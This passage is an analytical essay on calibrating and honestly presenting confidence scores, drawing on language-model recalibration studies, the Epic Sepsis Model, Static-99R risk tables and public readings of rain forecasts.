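Brier = calibration error − resolution + f̄(1 − f̄), where

calibration error = Σ μ_k (q_k − f_k)² and

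resolution = Σ μ_k (f_k − f̄)².

Calibration error here uses squared gaps, unlike ECE. Resolution is high when answers with different scores differ a lot in how often they are right, and higher resolution lowers the Brier score. The last part, f̄(1 − f̄), depends only on the system's overall accuracy, so changing the scores doesn't affect it. For the invented assistant's users, it is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21.

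The table compares five ways of scoring the assistant's answers. All the scores except the original 80% match frequencies among the users. To apply the language-based scores to the benchmark, we treat its questions as if first-language speakers had asked them.

| Scores | Calibration error, users | Resolution, users | Brier score, users | Brier score, benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% for every answer | 0.0100 | 0 | 0.2200 | 0.1600 |
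| 70% for every answer | 0 | 0 | 0.2100 | 0.1700 |
| By language | 0 | 0.0050 | 0.2050 | 0.1625 |
| By difficulty | 0 | 0.0200 | 0.1900 | 0.1400 |
| By both | 0 | 0.0214 | 0.1886 | 0.1405 |

As the expected-loss argument showed, changing a single score from 80% to 70% lowers expected loss for users by exactly as much as it raises it on the benchmark. Scores set by difficulty do better than both single scores in both populations, so a developer who cared about users and the benchmark would have no reason to keep either 80% or 70%. Scores set by language improve on 70% in both populations but are still slightly worse than 80% on the benchmark. Setting scores by both difficulty and language brings back a tiny trade-off. Compared with using difficulty alone, it lowers expected loss by 0.0014 for users and raises it by 0.0005 on the benchmark.

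The total possible improvement for users is a fall from 0.2200 to 0.1886. About two-thirds of it comes from resolution, or telling questions apart, which no single score can do. The other third comes from removing calibration error.

### Why the ranking stays the same

Temperature scaling and Platt scaling normally apply a strictly increasing function to the scores, so they leave the answers in the same order. The AUC depends only on this order, so it doesn't change, as Afrin and Shihab prove.

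Recalibration makes no difference to a company whose staff check the lowest-scoring fifth of a chatbot's answers, because they will check the same answers afterward. It helps a company whose staff check every answer with a score below 75%, since that rule relies on the number itself. After recalibration, they may check many more answers or many fewer.

Dataset shift can also damage the ranking of answers, which recalibration can't repair. In Afrin and Shihab's main experiments with language models as judges, a judge's AUC differed by 0.117 on average between the task used for fitting and the task used for testing. Some of this difference is noise, because each task had few items. The judges also ranked answers poorly to begin with, with an average AUC of 0.61, where 0.5 is chance. Recalibration sometimes made the ranking worse, because a fifth of the Platt fits had a slope of almost zero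 and gave nearly every answer the same score.

A more flexible function can change the order, but its only input is the original score. *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (Srey, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a small neural network that converts ten kinds of raw score into probabilities of being right. For Gemma-2-9B's stated confidence on the SciQ science questions, this reduced ECE from 44 points to 2, while AUC went from 0.636 to 0.633.

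Large gains in AUC occurred where the raw score had been misleading. One score calculated from Gemma's internal states had an AUC of 0.175 on PopQA, a set of questions about obscure people and things, because wrong answers tended to get higher scores than right ones. The network raised the AUC to 0.822, and simply reversing the order would have given 0.825. Srey and colleagues also prove that a score with little information about correctness must have an AUC close to 0.5. Converting that score into another number can't add the missing information, so a developer who wants a better ranking needs another input, such as the topic of the question.

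### Errors that remain within a recalibrated population

In *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata compared recalibration to a whole benchmark with recalibration by topic. They had Qwen3-8B, a small open model, answer questions from four benchmarks, then asked it in a separate step whether each answer was true or false. They used the probability it gave to "True" as the confidence score.

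On PopQA, the model answered 21% of the questions correctly, and its raw scores had a Brier score of 0.382. Recalibrating to the whole benchmark reduced this to 0.148. Giving every answer a score of 21% would have reduced it to 0.166, so more than nine-tenths of the improvement could have been achieved by knowing only how often the model is right on these questions, without using its scores.

Fedorova and colleagues also sorted the questions into overlapping topics by text similarity and measured squared calibration error within each topic. The table shows the results for PopQA.

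| Recalibration | Brier score | Average topic error | Worst topic error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.382 | 0.274 | 0.748 |
| Whole benchmark | 0.148 | 0.041 | 0.436 |
| By topic | 0.114 | 0.009 | 0.090 |

The square root of the error gives the typical gap between score and frequency. In the worst topic, this gap was still about 66 percentage points after recalibration to the whole benchmark, and 30 points after recalibration by topic. Most scores were low after recalibration to the whole benchmark, so the worst topic was probably one where the model usually answered correctly and its scores were far too low. The worst-topic figures are noisy because the smallest topics had about 40 test questions, but the average error over all topics also fell by more than three-quarters.

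Recalibration by topic still left large calibration errors within topics. On the computer-security questions in MMLU, answers with recalibrated scores between 70% and 80% had an average score of 76.1%, and 74.7% of them were right, so as a group they seemed well calibrated. For some of these answers, the model had treated more than one option as plausible in the reasoning it wrote before answering. Only 50.0% of these were right, compared with 90.6% of the others, though both groups had an average score of about 76%.

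The percentages imply 34 answers in the first group and 53 in the second. With groups of this size, a difference of 41 points is unlikely to be due to chance, but Fedorova and colleagues picked this example to illustrate the problem, and differences elsewhere may be smaller. Giving each group its own score would lower the Brier score for these 87 answers from 0.189 to 0.150.

To use this information, the researchers had another language model answer ten yes-or-no questions about each piece of reasoning, such as whether it expressed uncertainty or corrected an earlier claim. They then multicalibrated the scores on groups defined by the answers as well as on topics. This lowered the Brier score by 4.5% (on PopQA) to 15.0% (on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU) compared with using topics alone, and calibration within topics stayed about as good.

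These results give anyone who favors the narrowest reliable class a reason to consider how the model reached its answer, which can matter more than who is asking or what they ask about. On three of the four benchmarks, grouping answers by reasoning alone gave a lower Brier score than grouping them by topic alone.

### Using a recalibration on other questions

Fedorova and colleagues also fitted recalibrations on one benchmark and applied them unchanged to the others. The table gives the Brier scores for recalibration to a whole benchmark.

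| Recalibrated on | Tested on MMLU | Tested on MMLU-Pro | Tested on TriviaQA | Tested on PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (raw scores) | 0.233 | 0.359 | 0.294 | 0.382 |
| MMLU | 0.137 | 0.187 | 0.259 | 0.464 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.142 | 0.184 | 0.247 | 0.437 |
| TriviaQA | 0.195 | 0.255 | 0.209 | 0.242 |
| PopQA | 0.439 | 0.461 | 0.319 | 0.148 |

In five of the 12 transfers, the recalibrated scores were worse than the raw ones. All five involve PopQA, where the model's accuracy was 21%, compared with 62% to 83% on the other benchmarks. Recalibrating to PopQA lowered the Brier score there by 0.234 and raised it on MMLU by 0.206. The invented example has the same conflict between 70% and 80%, but here it is about 20 times as large. Recalibrating to the wrong population does little harm when the two populations are similar. On MMLU-Pro, scores recalibrated on MMLU were almost as good as scores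 recalibrated on MMLU-Pro.

Scores recalibrated only on the reasoning groups transferred much better. Those fitted on PopQA had a Brier score of 0.240 on MMLU, close to the 0.233 of the raw scores, and those fitted on MMLU scored 0.245 on PopQA. In 11 of the 12 transfers, they did better than scores recalibrated on both reasoning groups and topics. An expression of doubt may mean much the same on every benchmark, while a topic on one benchmark may have no counterpart on another.

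Better groups reduced the extra error from recalibrating on the wrong population but didn't eliminate it. When the groups combined topics and reasoning, the Brier score on PopQA was 0.109 after recalibrating on PopQA itself and 0.169 at best after recalibrating on another benchmark.

Afrin and Shihab tested more tasks, with much less data on each. They made 1,176 transfers in total, using 13 judges, eight tasks and answers from two models. The rates of harm mentioned earlier, 34% for Platt scaling fitted on the wrong task and 9% for temperature scaling with 16 labels from the right one, come from the main set of 448 transfers.

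The 9% and 34% figures differ in method as well as in the source of the labels, and each test used just 24 answers. If half of those answers are right, the observed accuracy has a standard error of 10 points, so some good adjustments will look harmful by chance. The figures' 95% confidence intervals (0–24% and 18–48%) overlap. But the second model's answers showed the same pattern, with rates of 5% and 24%.

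Recalibrating on a different task did more harm when the raw scores were better. For four newer judges, whose raw Brier scores were lower (better) on average, Platt scaling fitted on another task made the scores worse in 55% of transfers.

Afrin and Shihab use a simple example to prove that unlabelled cases alone can't guarantee calibration. Two populations look identical until someone checks the answers, but the system is right 25% of the time in one and 75% in the other. The developer has to choose the same score for both. A score of 50% is off by 25 points in each, and any other score is off by more than that in one of them.

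Knowing the new population's overall accuracy isn't enough either. Suppose a system gives half its answers a score of 25% and half a score of 75%, and both scores are accurate. In a new population, the scores might still be split evenly, but the answers scored 25% might be right 75% of the time and those scored 75% right only 25% of the time. The system would still be right 50% of the time overall, but every score would be off by 50 points.

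According to Moreo, the recent methods for recalibrating without labels from the new population rely instead on assumptions about how the populations differ, the two most important being covariate shift and label shift. A correction based on the wrong assumption can do harm. When Afrin and Shihab applied a standard correction for label shift to real tasks, it worsened the Brier score in 49% of transfers, although it had worked in simulations where the label-shift assumption was true.

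### The Epic Sepsis Model

Hundreds of American hospitals use a model from the electronic health records company Epic to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes.

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the first version of the Epic Sepsis Model on 27,697 patients and found an AUC of 0.63, much lower than Epic had reported. Jercich, in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, reports that the model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis and that the researchers described its ranking and calibration as poor. Recalibrating the model to the hospital's patients could have corrected the overall level of the scores, but the AUC would have stayed at 0.63.

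Epic disputed the study, partly over which patients had sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used billing codes to define sepsis, which the researcher considers imprecise. A score's calibration therefore depends on the definition of the outcome as well as the choice of patients.

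Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022 that hospitals can retrain on their own past patients. Unlike recalibration, retraining can improve the ranking of patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) studied 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems that had each retrained the model. For each system, they found the cut-off that would catch 60% of sepsis cases.

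| Health system | Visits with sepsis | AUC | Cut-off | Flagged visits with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The old version's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 across the sites, and the new version did better at every one. But even after local retraining, the same score meant different things at different sites. A score of 30 was far above the cut-off in Michigan and below it at Emory. The model ranked patients better at the two systems where more of the cases began in the emergency department, and Wong and colleagues suggest that sepsis is easier to predict when it starts before admission. They can't tell how much retraining helped because all four systems had retrained the model.

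Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) explain in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* that a higher score means a higher risk but isn't an absolute probability. If 37 meant a 37% chance of sepsis during the visit, at least 37% of the flagged visits at Emory should have involved sepsis, but only 25% did. The share was also below the cut-off at the other three systems, though only slightly in Michigan.

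Tuttle and colleagues tested the second version, without local retraining, on 31,951 stays at three hospitals near Boston. They analysed the same scores in two ways. In the first, they treated each stay as a case and used the patient's highest score, counting only scores from the eight hours before onset for patients who developed sepsis. In the second, they checked the scores every hour against whether sepsis followed within eight hours.

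When each hospital stay counted as one case, the AUC was 0.86, and 14.5% of the patients who reached a score of 25 had sepsis, or about six false alarms for every true one. When each hourly prediction counted as a case, the AUC was 0.62 and the share was 4%, or 24 false alarms for every true one. If a hospital recalibrated the score using whole stays, a nurse responding to an alert would see a risk more than three times too high for the next eight hours. This would happen even with the right patients and scores, because the nurse's decision concerns those eight hours rather than the whole stay.

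The AUC of 0.86 is within the range for the four retrained systems, so ranking by stay doesn't clearly show that retraining helps. Tuttle and colleagues cite a test of a retrained version elsewhere that had an AUC of 0.89 by stay and 0.84 by prediction. The 0.84 is much better than their 0.62, but a comparison between different hospitals can't show that retraining caused the difference.

### How long a local recalibration lasts

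Even after a model is recalibrated to exactly the right patients, the agreement between its predicted frequencies and the observed ones can worsen over time. This is called *calibration drift*. *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models* attributes it to changes in patients, disease rates and health policy.

Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, recorded how often models needed recalibration. They trained three models on operations at US veterans' hospitals in 2013, then followed them through about 1.6 million later operations up to 2023. An automatic detector prompted an update when calibration got worse.

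The model that predicted death within 30 days needed recalibration in 2014 and 2018, but not in the remaining five years or so. The pneumonia model needed it four times. The model for unplanned readmission needed it six times: twice in 2014, once each in 2017 and 2018, and twice in 2020, the first year of the coronavirus pandemic. For the same group of hospitals, a recalibration could last less than a year or about five years, depending on the outcome and the period. These intervals also depend on how sensitive the detector was.

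A fixed schedule would not have caught every change in time. Davis and colleagues mention a sepsis model that was temporarily shut down because its alerts rose by 43% early in the pandemic. Their own updates, which recalibrated to all patients together, sometimes narrowed the gaps in performance between Black and white patients and between women and men, sometimes widened them and sometimes made no difference.

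Drift often affects calibration much more than ranking, which makes it well suited to recalibration. Van Calster and colleagues describe kidney injury models, developed on patients from 2003, that increasingly overestimated risk up to 2012 while their AUC stayed near 0.75. *Algorithmovigilance in AI-Based Oral-Health Surveillance* reports a similar pattern for a model of severe tooth loss based on a large American health survey from 2016. By 2024, the model's AUC had fallen only from 0.864 to 0.850, but the number of actual cases per 100 predicted had fallen from 101 to 79.

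In a different national survey, however, there were 135 cases for every 100 that the same tooth-loss model predicted. Lowering its estimates to match the first survey in 2024 would have increased its error in this one. Updating a model for one population can therefore make it less accurate for another.

When drift changes mainly the overall level of risk, a small adjustment may be enough. In *Temporal maintenance of an adolescent suicide attempt screening score in national surveys*, Ma, Jia and Zhang found that adjusting the intercept was more reliable than refitting the whole model when they had few recent outcomes. A newer model wasn't necessarily better, and routine updates could themselves add variation.

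All these models were medical, and each stayed the same until someone updated it. No comparable record appears to exist for the confidence scores of language models, and a developer may also replace one language model with another. On the law-school logic puzzles, GPT-4o was overconfident and GPT-o3 was underconfident, so a recalibration that lowered GPT-4o's scores to the right level would have made GPT-o3's scores worse.

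## Who chooses the population, and what the reader of the number is told

Whoever recalibrates a confidence score has to choose which cases to use, and the people who read the score seldom hear about it. American courts have faced a more public version of this problem with Static-99R, a scale that estimates the risk that a man with a record of sexual offending will reoffend. Its developers have published several tables that convert the same score into different probabilities, and an expert witness who uses the scale has to pick one.

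### One score, several probabilities

An evaluator scores ten facts about the man, including his age at release, his earlier sexual offences and whether any victim was a stranger. Totals run from −3 to 12, and men with higher totals reoffend more often. The evaluator then looks up the estimated share of men with the same total who face a new charge or conviction for a sexual offence within a given time.

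*Static-99R & Static-2002R Evaluators' Workbook* (Helmus, Lee and colleagues, 2021) provides two tables for this step. One uses routine samples, which roughly represent all men charged with or convicted of sexual offences in a particular place. Of 7,244 such men, 483 (7%) reoffended within five years. The other uses high-risk samples of men whom the authorities had already selected as especially risky or in need of treatment. Of 860 such men, 164 (19%) reoffended.

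| Score | Routine, 5 years | High-risk, 5 years | Routine, 20 years | High-risk, 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.6% | 11.3% | 8.9% | 22.3% |
| 4 | 9.2% | 17.3% | 17.2% | 32.2% |
| 6 | 17.6% | 25.7% | 31.2% | 44.5% |
| 7 | 23.7% | 30.7% | 40.2% | 51.1% |
| 8 | 31.0% | 36.3% | 50.3% | 58.0% |

The 20-year figures are projections from shorter studies. A man with a score of 6 has a probability of 17.6% to 44.5%, depending on the table and the period. The choice of table matters less at the top of the scale, where the five-year figures for a score of 10 are 48.7% and 48.4%.

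Sampling error alone doesn't explain the gap between the tables. *What Sexual Recidivism Rates Are Associated With Static-99R and Static-2002R Scores?* compared 21 studies covering 8,805 men and found strong evidence that men in routine samples reoffended less than men in high-risk ones. The selection used information that the scale leaves out. In *Estimating the Probability of Sexual Recidivism Among Men Charged or Convicted*, Helmus (2021) reports that rates at a given score most likely differ because the men have different numbers of changeable risk factors, which Static-99R doesn't count. By Salmon's test, those factors belong in the definition of the class.

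According to Helmus, scales like this one rank offenders fairly consistently across samples, but their absolute probabilities vary. The ranking is enough for most purposes, such as deciding whom to treat first, but not for civil commitment. As of 2015, 20 US states and the District of Columbia had laws allowing the state to detain some sexual offenders after they had served their sentences. Most of these laws refer to some level of risk, and in Washington State the standard is a probability above 50%. Helmus finds it ironic that a decision that takes away so much liberty should depend on the least reliable figure the scales provide. For a man with a score of 7, the 20-year probability is below the 50% standard on the routine table and just above it on the high-risk table.

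### The side that hired the evaluator

In *Static-99R Reporting Practices in Sexually Violent Predator Cases*, Chevalier, Boccaccini and colleagues (2015) asked 109 evaluators how they reported and interpreted scores in commitment cases. At the time, the developers offered four comparison groups. Evaluators who usually worked for the defence were more likely to favour routine samples, five-year rates and statements of how uncertain the estimate was, while those who usually worked for the prosecution were more likely to favour high-risk samples and ten-year rates. For a man with a score of 6, the 2021 tables would give a five-year rate of 17.6% using routine samples and a ten-year rate of 37.3% using high-risk samples.

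Evaluators employed by state agencies had practices closer to the prosecution's, and were more likely than the other evaluators to say that choosing a comparison group was at least somewhat difficult.

Working for one side may gradually shape an evaluator's opinions, or lawyers may hire evaluators whose opinions already suit them. Palo Alto University's *Adversarial Allegiance Appears Evident in Static-99R Score Reporting and Interpretation*, a summary of the survey for practitioners, mentions both explanations, but the survey can't distinguish between them. Chevalier and colleagues accept that ethical professionals can disagree about the best way to report a score, but they are worried because the disagreements so closely match which side the evaluators work for. The survey asked evaluators about their practices and did not check their reports, so it doesn't show how often the choice of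 table affected a verdict.

The evaluators may well have been sincere. *Psychopathy Checklist-Revised Use and Reporting Practices in Sexually Violent Predator Evaluations* found that evaluators tended to accept that others might be biased when scoring risk scales, including Static-99R, but not that they themselves might be.

Strict scoring rules help. Helmus cites research in which evaluators' scores favoured the side that hired them much less on Static-99R than on a more subjective psychopathy scale. The rules leave little room to change a man's total, but an evaluator can still change the probability by choosing another table. Cheng proposed comparing classes by statistical fit in response to this kind of manipulation, but that works only if both sides have the data. *Static-99 and 99R Developmental Timeline* (2015), a history by critics of the scale, reports that a Wisconsin court excluded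 Static-99R from a case in 2012 after its developers had repeatedly refused to share their data.

### What the revisions changed

The critics' history describes frequent changes in the advice on which table to use. In October 2008, a colleague of the developers told evaluators to report a range, taking the lower figure from one sample and the upper figure from a high-risk sample. A month later, one of the developers and a government evaluator proposed matching each man to a sample using an untested list of characteristics. By 2012, there were four comparison groups, and evaluators chose among three of them by counting risk factors that were not on the scale.

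In 2014, the developers announced that they would keep only the routine and high-risk groups. Evaluators were to use the routine table unless they had local figures based on at least 100 reoffenders, or a strong case-specific reason to use the high-risk table. The 2021 workbook keeps the routine table as the default. In one of its examples, the evaluator measures a man's other risk factors with a second scale. The man scores 30 points, close to the high-risk samples' average of 27.2, so the evaluator uses the high-risk table. Using a second scale is more systematic than relying on an impression, but the evaluator would still have to use judgment if a man scored between the routine and high-risk averages.

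The probabilities changed too. The table shows three versions of the five-year rates for high-risk men, and the rates observed in the older data.

| Score | Old table | Observed in the old data | Critics' recalculation | Current table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 31.2% | 28.0% | 26.1% | 25.7% |
| 9 | 52.4% | 40.4% | 41.7% | 42.2% |
| 10 | 59.7% | 54.5% | 47.5% | 48.4% |

The recalculation comes from Donaldson, Abbott and Michie (2012), in *Problems with the Static-99R Prediction Estimates and Confidence Intervals*. They noticed that the old table's figures were higher than the observed rates at every score from 3 to 10, which shouldn't happen when a curve is fitted to the data it describes. The developers had used 20 studies of all kinds of offenders to estimate how steeply risk rises with the score. Risk rises less steeply in the high-risk samples, so the old table exaggerated the risk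 of high-scoring men. The developers later corrected the method. In the current five-year tables, no listed score has a predicted rate as high as 50%.

They also removed the largest high-risk sample, 433 men from a state hospital in Bridgewater, Massachusetts, with data from 1959 to 1984. Donaldson and colleagues had argued that figures from that era should not apply to present-day offenders. But removing the sample made the remaining estimates less certain, so Elwood, Kelley and Mund (2017) published alternative tables in *The 2015 Static-99R* that include the Bridgewater men. An evaluator using the high-risk group could therefore choose between two sets of probabilities.

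Correcting the curve fixed a mistake, because the old figures did not match even the men they described. Removing the Bridgewater men instead changed the reference class, and experts can reasonably disagree about whether it is better to keep old data or to have less data.

A later update, in 2021, mattered less. New samples, several of them American, lowered the five-year routine figure for a score of 6 from 20.5% to 17.6%. According to a passage reproduced in Palo Alto University's *Can Evaluators Be Confident in the Relative Risk Differences*, such changes are unlikely to affect many decisions, and risk factors outside the scale make a much larger difference. The survey by Chevalier and colleagues came before the developers reduced the four groups to two, so it can't show whether the simpler choice has brought the two sides closer.

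### What people take a percentage to refer to

Lawyers in a commitment case can ask the expert which table a probability came from, but people who see a percentage in daily life usually can't. They may also have quite different ideas of what it refers to.

Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues (2005), in *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow*, asked pedestrians in Amsterdam, Athens, Berlin, Milan and New York what that forecast means, using both multiple-choice and open-ended questions. To meteorologists, it means that at least a trace of rain falls the next day in 3 out of 10 cases when conditions are like today's. New York was the only city where most people gave this interpretation. People in each of the European cities judged it the least appropriate option. They preferred the interpretation that it would rain for 30% of the time, and their second choice was that it would rain in 30% of the area.

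The meteorologists' interpretation includes a reference class, days that follow conditions like today's. Many of the Europeans instead took the number to be a share of the hours in one day or of the land in one region. People can often decide whether to take an umbrella without knowing which interpretation is right, but someone planning a wedding might be happy with light rain for 30% of the day and very unhappy with a 30% chance of a washout.

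No published study appears to have asked people the same question about AI confidence scores. A user who sees 80% next to a long answer might think that four-fifths of its statements are correct, that four-fifths of the sources agree, or that the assistant would give the same answer four times out of five. A user who thinks the first might accept the answer as mostly right when it is wrong in every important respect, or search a fully correct answer for the fifth they assume is wrong.

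The Static-99R workbook's sample reports suggest a clearer way to express a score. They state how many of 100 men with the same score would face a new charge or conviction, and how many would not. An assistant could similarly display "Of every 100 answers that received this score on our users' questions, 70 were right." This states what is being counted and where the cases come from. Some readers may still misunderstand it, since the Europeans were offered the correct interpretation of the rain forecast and rejected it.

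### What the reader already knows

A user who fully understands a score may still have information that the system lacks. In *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) consider a doctor who assesses skin conditions from photographs with help from an image classifier. If the classifier's probabilities are calibrated and the doctor knows nothing relevant beyond what the classifier can use, the doctor does best to act on those probabilities directly. But the doctor may also have talked to the patient. The classifier's 80% is then an average over patients who would tell the doctor different things, and it may be wrong for those who say what this patient said.

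The following invented figures cover 200 answers from a system that gives each answer a score of either 60% or 80%. Before seeing the score, the user says whether the answer seems right.

| System's score | User doubts the answer | User agrees with the answer | All answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 44 of 80 right (55%) | 16 of 20 right (80%) | 60 of 100 right (60%) |
| 80% | 10 of 20 right (50%) | 70 of 80 right (87.5%) | 80 of 100 right (80%) |

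Both scores are calibrated, and at each score the user's opinion helps predict whether the answer is right. But when the user has doubts, answers scored 80% are right less often than those scored 60%. If a wrong answer costs £100 and a check costs £48, checking is worthwhile when the chance of a right answer is below 52%. A user who doubts an answer should then check it if it scored 80% and accept it if it scored 60%. Few people would discover this rule, because it requires them to trust the lower score more.

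Corvelo Benz and Gomez-Rodriguez showed in 2023 that a score calibrated on average can mislead even a rational user in this way, and that calibrating it jointly with the user's own confidence removes the problem. For these 200 answers, the developer would replace the two scores with the four frequencies in the middle columns. A higher score would then always mean a more reliable answer, whatever the user thought beforehand. If a check cost £25, users would lose £4,500 in total by following the original scores and £3,900 by following the joint scores.

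This is a form of multicalibration in which the user's opinion helps to define the groups. Hullman and colleagues write the requirement as

P(correct | user's probability, system's probability, displayed score = s) = s.

Ideally, the score would also be calibrated for everything the user knows. Hullman and colleagues think it may be more realistic to use the user's own probability, because what the user knows can be as complex as an image. The developer then needs to know only how often answers are right when the user has doubts, not why the user has them.

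People don't always use extra information well. Helmus describes a study of 441 men released from prison in Minnesota in 2012. A scale's risk levels were strongly related to later arrests for sexual offences. A committee that included a prison warden, a police officer and a treatment specialist considered the scale results and other information, then set its own levels, which had little or no relation to the arrests. Joint calibration offers some protection against this because it tests whether the user's opinion is informative. If answers the user doubts are right as often as others with the same score, the joint score is the same as the original.

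The method also requires more data. Dividing 900 labelled answers by five levels of the system's score and five levels of user confidence would leave an average of 36 answers in each of the 25 groups. With 36 answers, a frequency of 70% has a standard error of nearly 8 percentage points. The developer would probably have to combine many users, even though a pharmacist's doubt about a drug interaction deserves more weight than a beginner's. The choice of population then involves the people who read the scores as well as the questions they ask.

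### Which scores deceive

Suppose three developers offer the invented assistant, which is right on 80% of benchmark questions and 70% of users' questions. The first displays 70% and explains that the assistant was right this often on a sample of its users' questions. The second displays 80% without explanation, and chose the benchmark because it gives the higher number. The third displays whatever confidence score the model outputs, which nobody has compared with its accuracy on any population.

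The first developer's score is honest, even if it is inaccurate for some users. The second developer could argue that the 80% is honest too, because it is a true frequency and, on the sceptical view, nobody can say that 70% is the assistant's real accuracy. On this argument, any false belief comes from an assumption the user made.

This defence is weak because the developer knows what users will assume. A restaurant that displays another branch's hygiene certificate is displaying a genuine document, but customers will think it applies to the kitchen that cooks their food. The sceptic is right that the 80% figure is true of some population, but that doesn't make it acceptable to let users think it is true of their questions.

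The same 80% could also come from a developer who has only benchmark data and has never thought about the difference. Users would end up with the same false belief, but because of the developer's carelessness rather than deception. The number alone can't show which it was. Similarly, one report can't show whether an evaluator chose the high-risk table sincerely, although the pattern among 109 evaluators gives us reason to worry. If most companies calibrated their scores on whatever population made their own product look best, that would be suspicious even if every company had a respectable explanation.

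In the Static-99R workbook, Helmus and colleagues tell evaluators to report scores consistently and not to select figures that push the reader towards a particular conclusion. A developer could adopt a similar safeguard by choosing the population before measuring accuracy on it and using the same kind of population for every new version.

A developer might also choose a population with the good intention of making people careful, by calibrating on hard questions alone and displaying 60% to everyone. But if a check costs £35, checking is worthwhile only when the chance that an answer is correct is below 65%. Users who saw 60% would check all 900 answers for £31,500, while accepting them all would have cost £27,000. The developer would also have made that decision for users without telling them.

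The third developer could compare the model's stated confidence to a person saying "I'm 80% sure." We don't usually expect them to have kept a record, and we don't call them a liar if they are right only 70% of the time. However, a model's figure can depend on things that have nothing to do with whether the answer is right. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, six models stated percentages that were 18 points higher on average when an answer appeared as their own than when the same answer appeared as the user's. Since the answers were equally accurate in both cases, the percentages can't have been calibrated in both.

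Displaying such a figure without comment is misleading if users take it for a track record, and deceptive if the developer is counting on that. Labelling it as the model's own untested estimate would be honest but would give users little reason to rely on it. An honest score can also be less accurate than a deceptive one. The second developer's deceptive score is 10 points too high on average, while an untested score shown with no intent to mislead could be wrong by much more, as Claude Sonnet 4's stated confidence was on HaluEval.

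### Whether naming the population is enough

If the second developer added "on our benchmark" to the 80%, the statement would be true. Users could ask how much their own questions resemble the benchmark, and outsiders could check the figure. There is a good case for requiring no more than this, because it respects people's ability to judge for themselves and doesn't require the developer to solve the reference class problem first. On Hájek's account, the claim was missing a population, which the developer would now have supplied. The European rules that will require providers of high-risk systems to describe performance for particular groups have a similar aim.

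An expert using Static-99R can name the population and still leave out important information. For example, the expert might tell a jury that 25.7% of high-risk men with this score reoffended within five years. If the jurors never hear that the figure is 17.6% for routine samples, they can't see that there was a choice of population. The name can also be vague. Competing tables for "the high-risk group" differed in whether they included the Bridgewater men.

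How a risk is presented affects how large it seems, even when the population stays the same. In routine samples, a man with a score of 6 has a 17.6% chance of reoffending within five years, and men with his score reoffend at about 3.8 times the rate of men with the median score. Helmus and colleagues report that people tend to perceive more risk when they see ratios or risk levels than when they see reoffending rates. They recommend giving all the measures in most cases, partly because this leaves less room for bias.

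A developer may also know more about the user than it puts on the label. Suppose the invented assistant's developer can tell when someone is writing in a language other than their first, and knows that the assistant is right on 60% of such users' questions. The developer still displays "70% on all our users' questions." The label is accurate, but if a wrong answer costs £100 and a check costs £35, these users will accept answers they would have checked if they had been told 60%. Accepting all 300 answers costs them £12,000, while checking them all would have cost £10,500.

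Critics of mere labelling would say that the developer has misled these users by withholding a figure that would have changed their decision. Its defenders can reply that the developer has hundreds of figures, that showing them all would help nobody, and that some people would object to a lower score based on the language they write in. These are good reasons not to display every figure next to every answer, but they don't justify hiding a large and well-measured difference. The developer could display the general score, publish the figures for the groups it has measured, and warn users when a much lower figure applies to questions like theirs. It could also say how it chose the population. A developer can openly explain that it used the only questions for which it had correct answers, but it would probably prefer not to disclose that it chose the set that gave the highest score.
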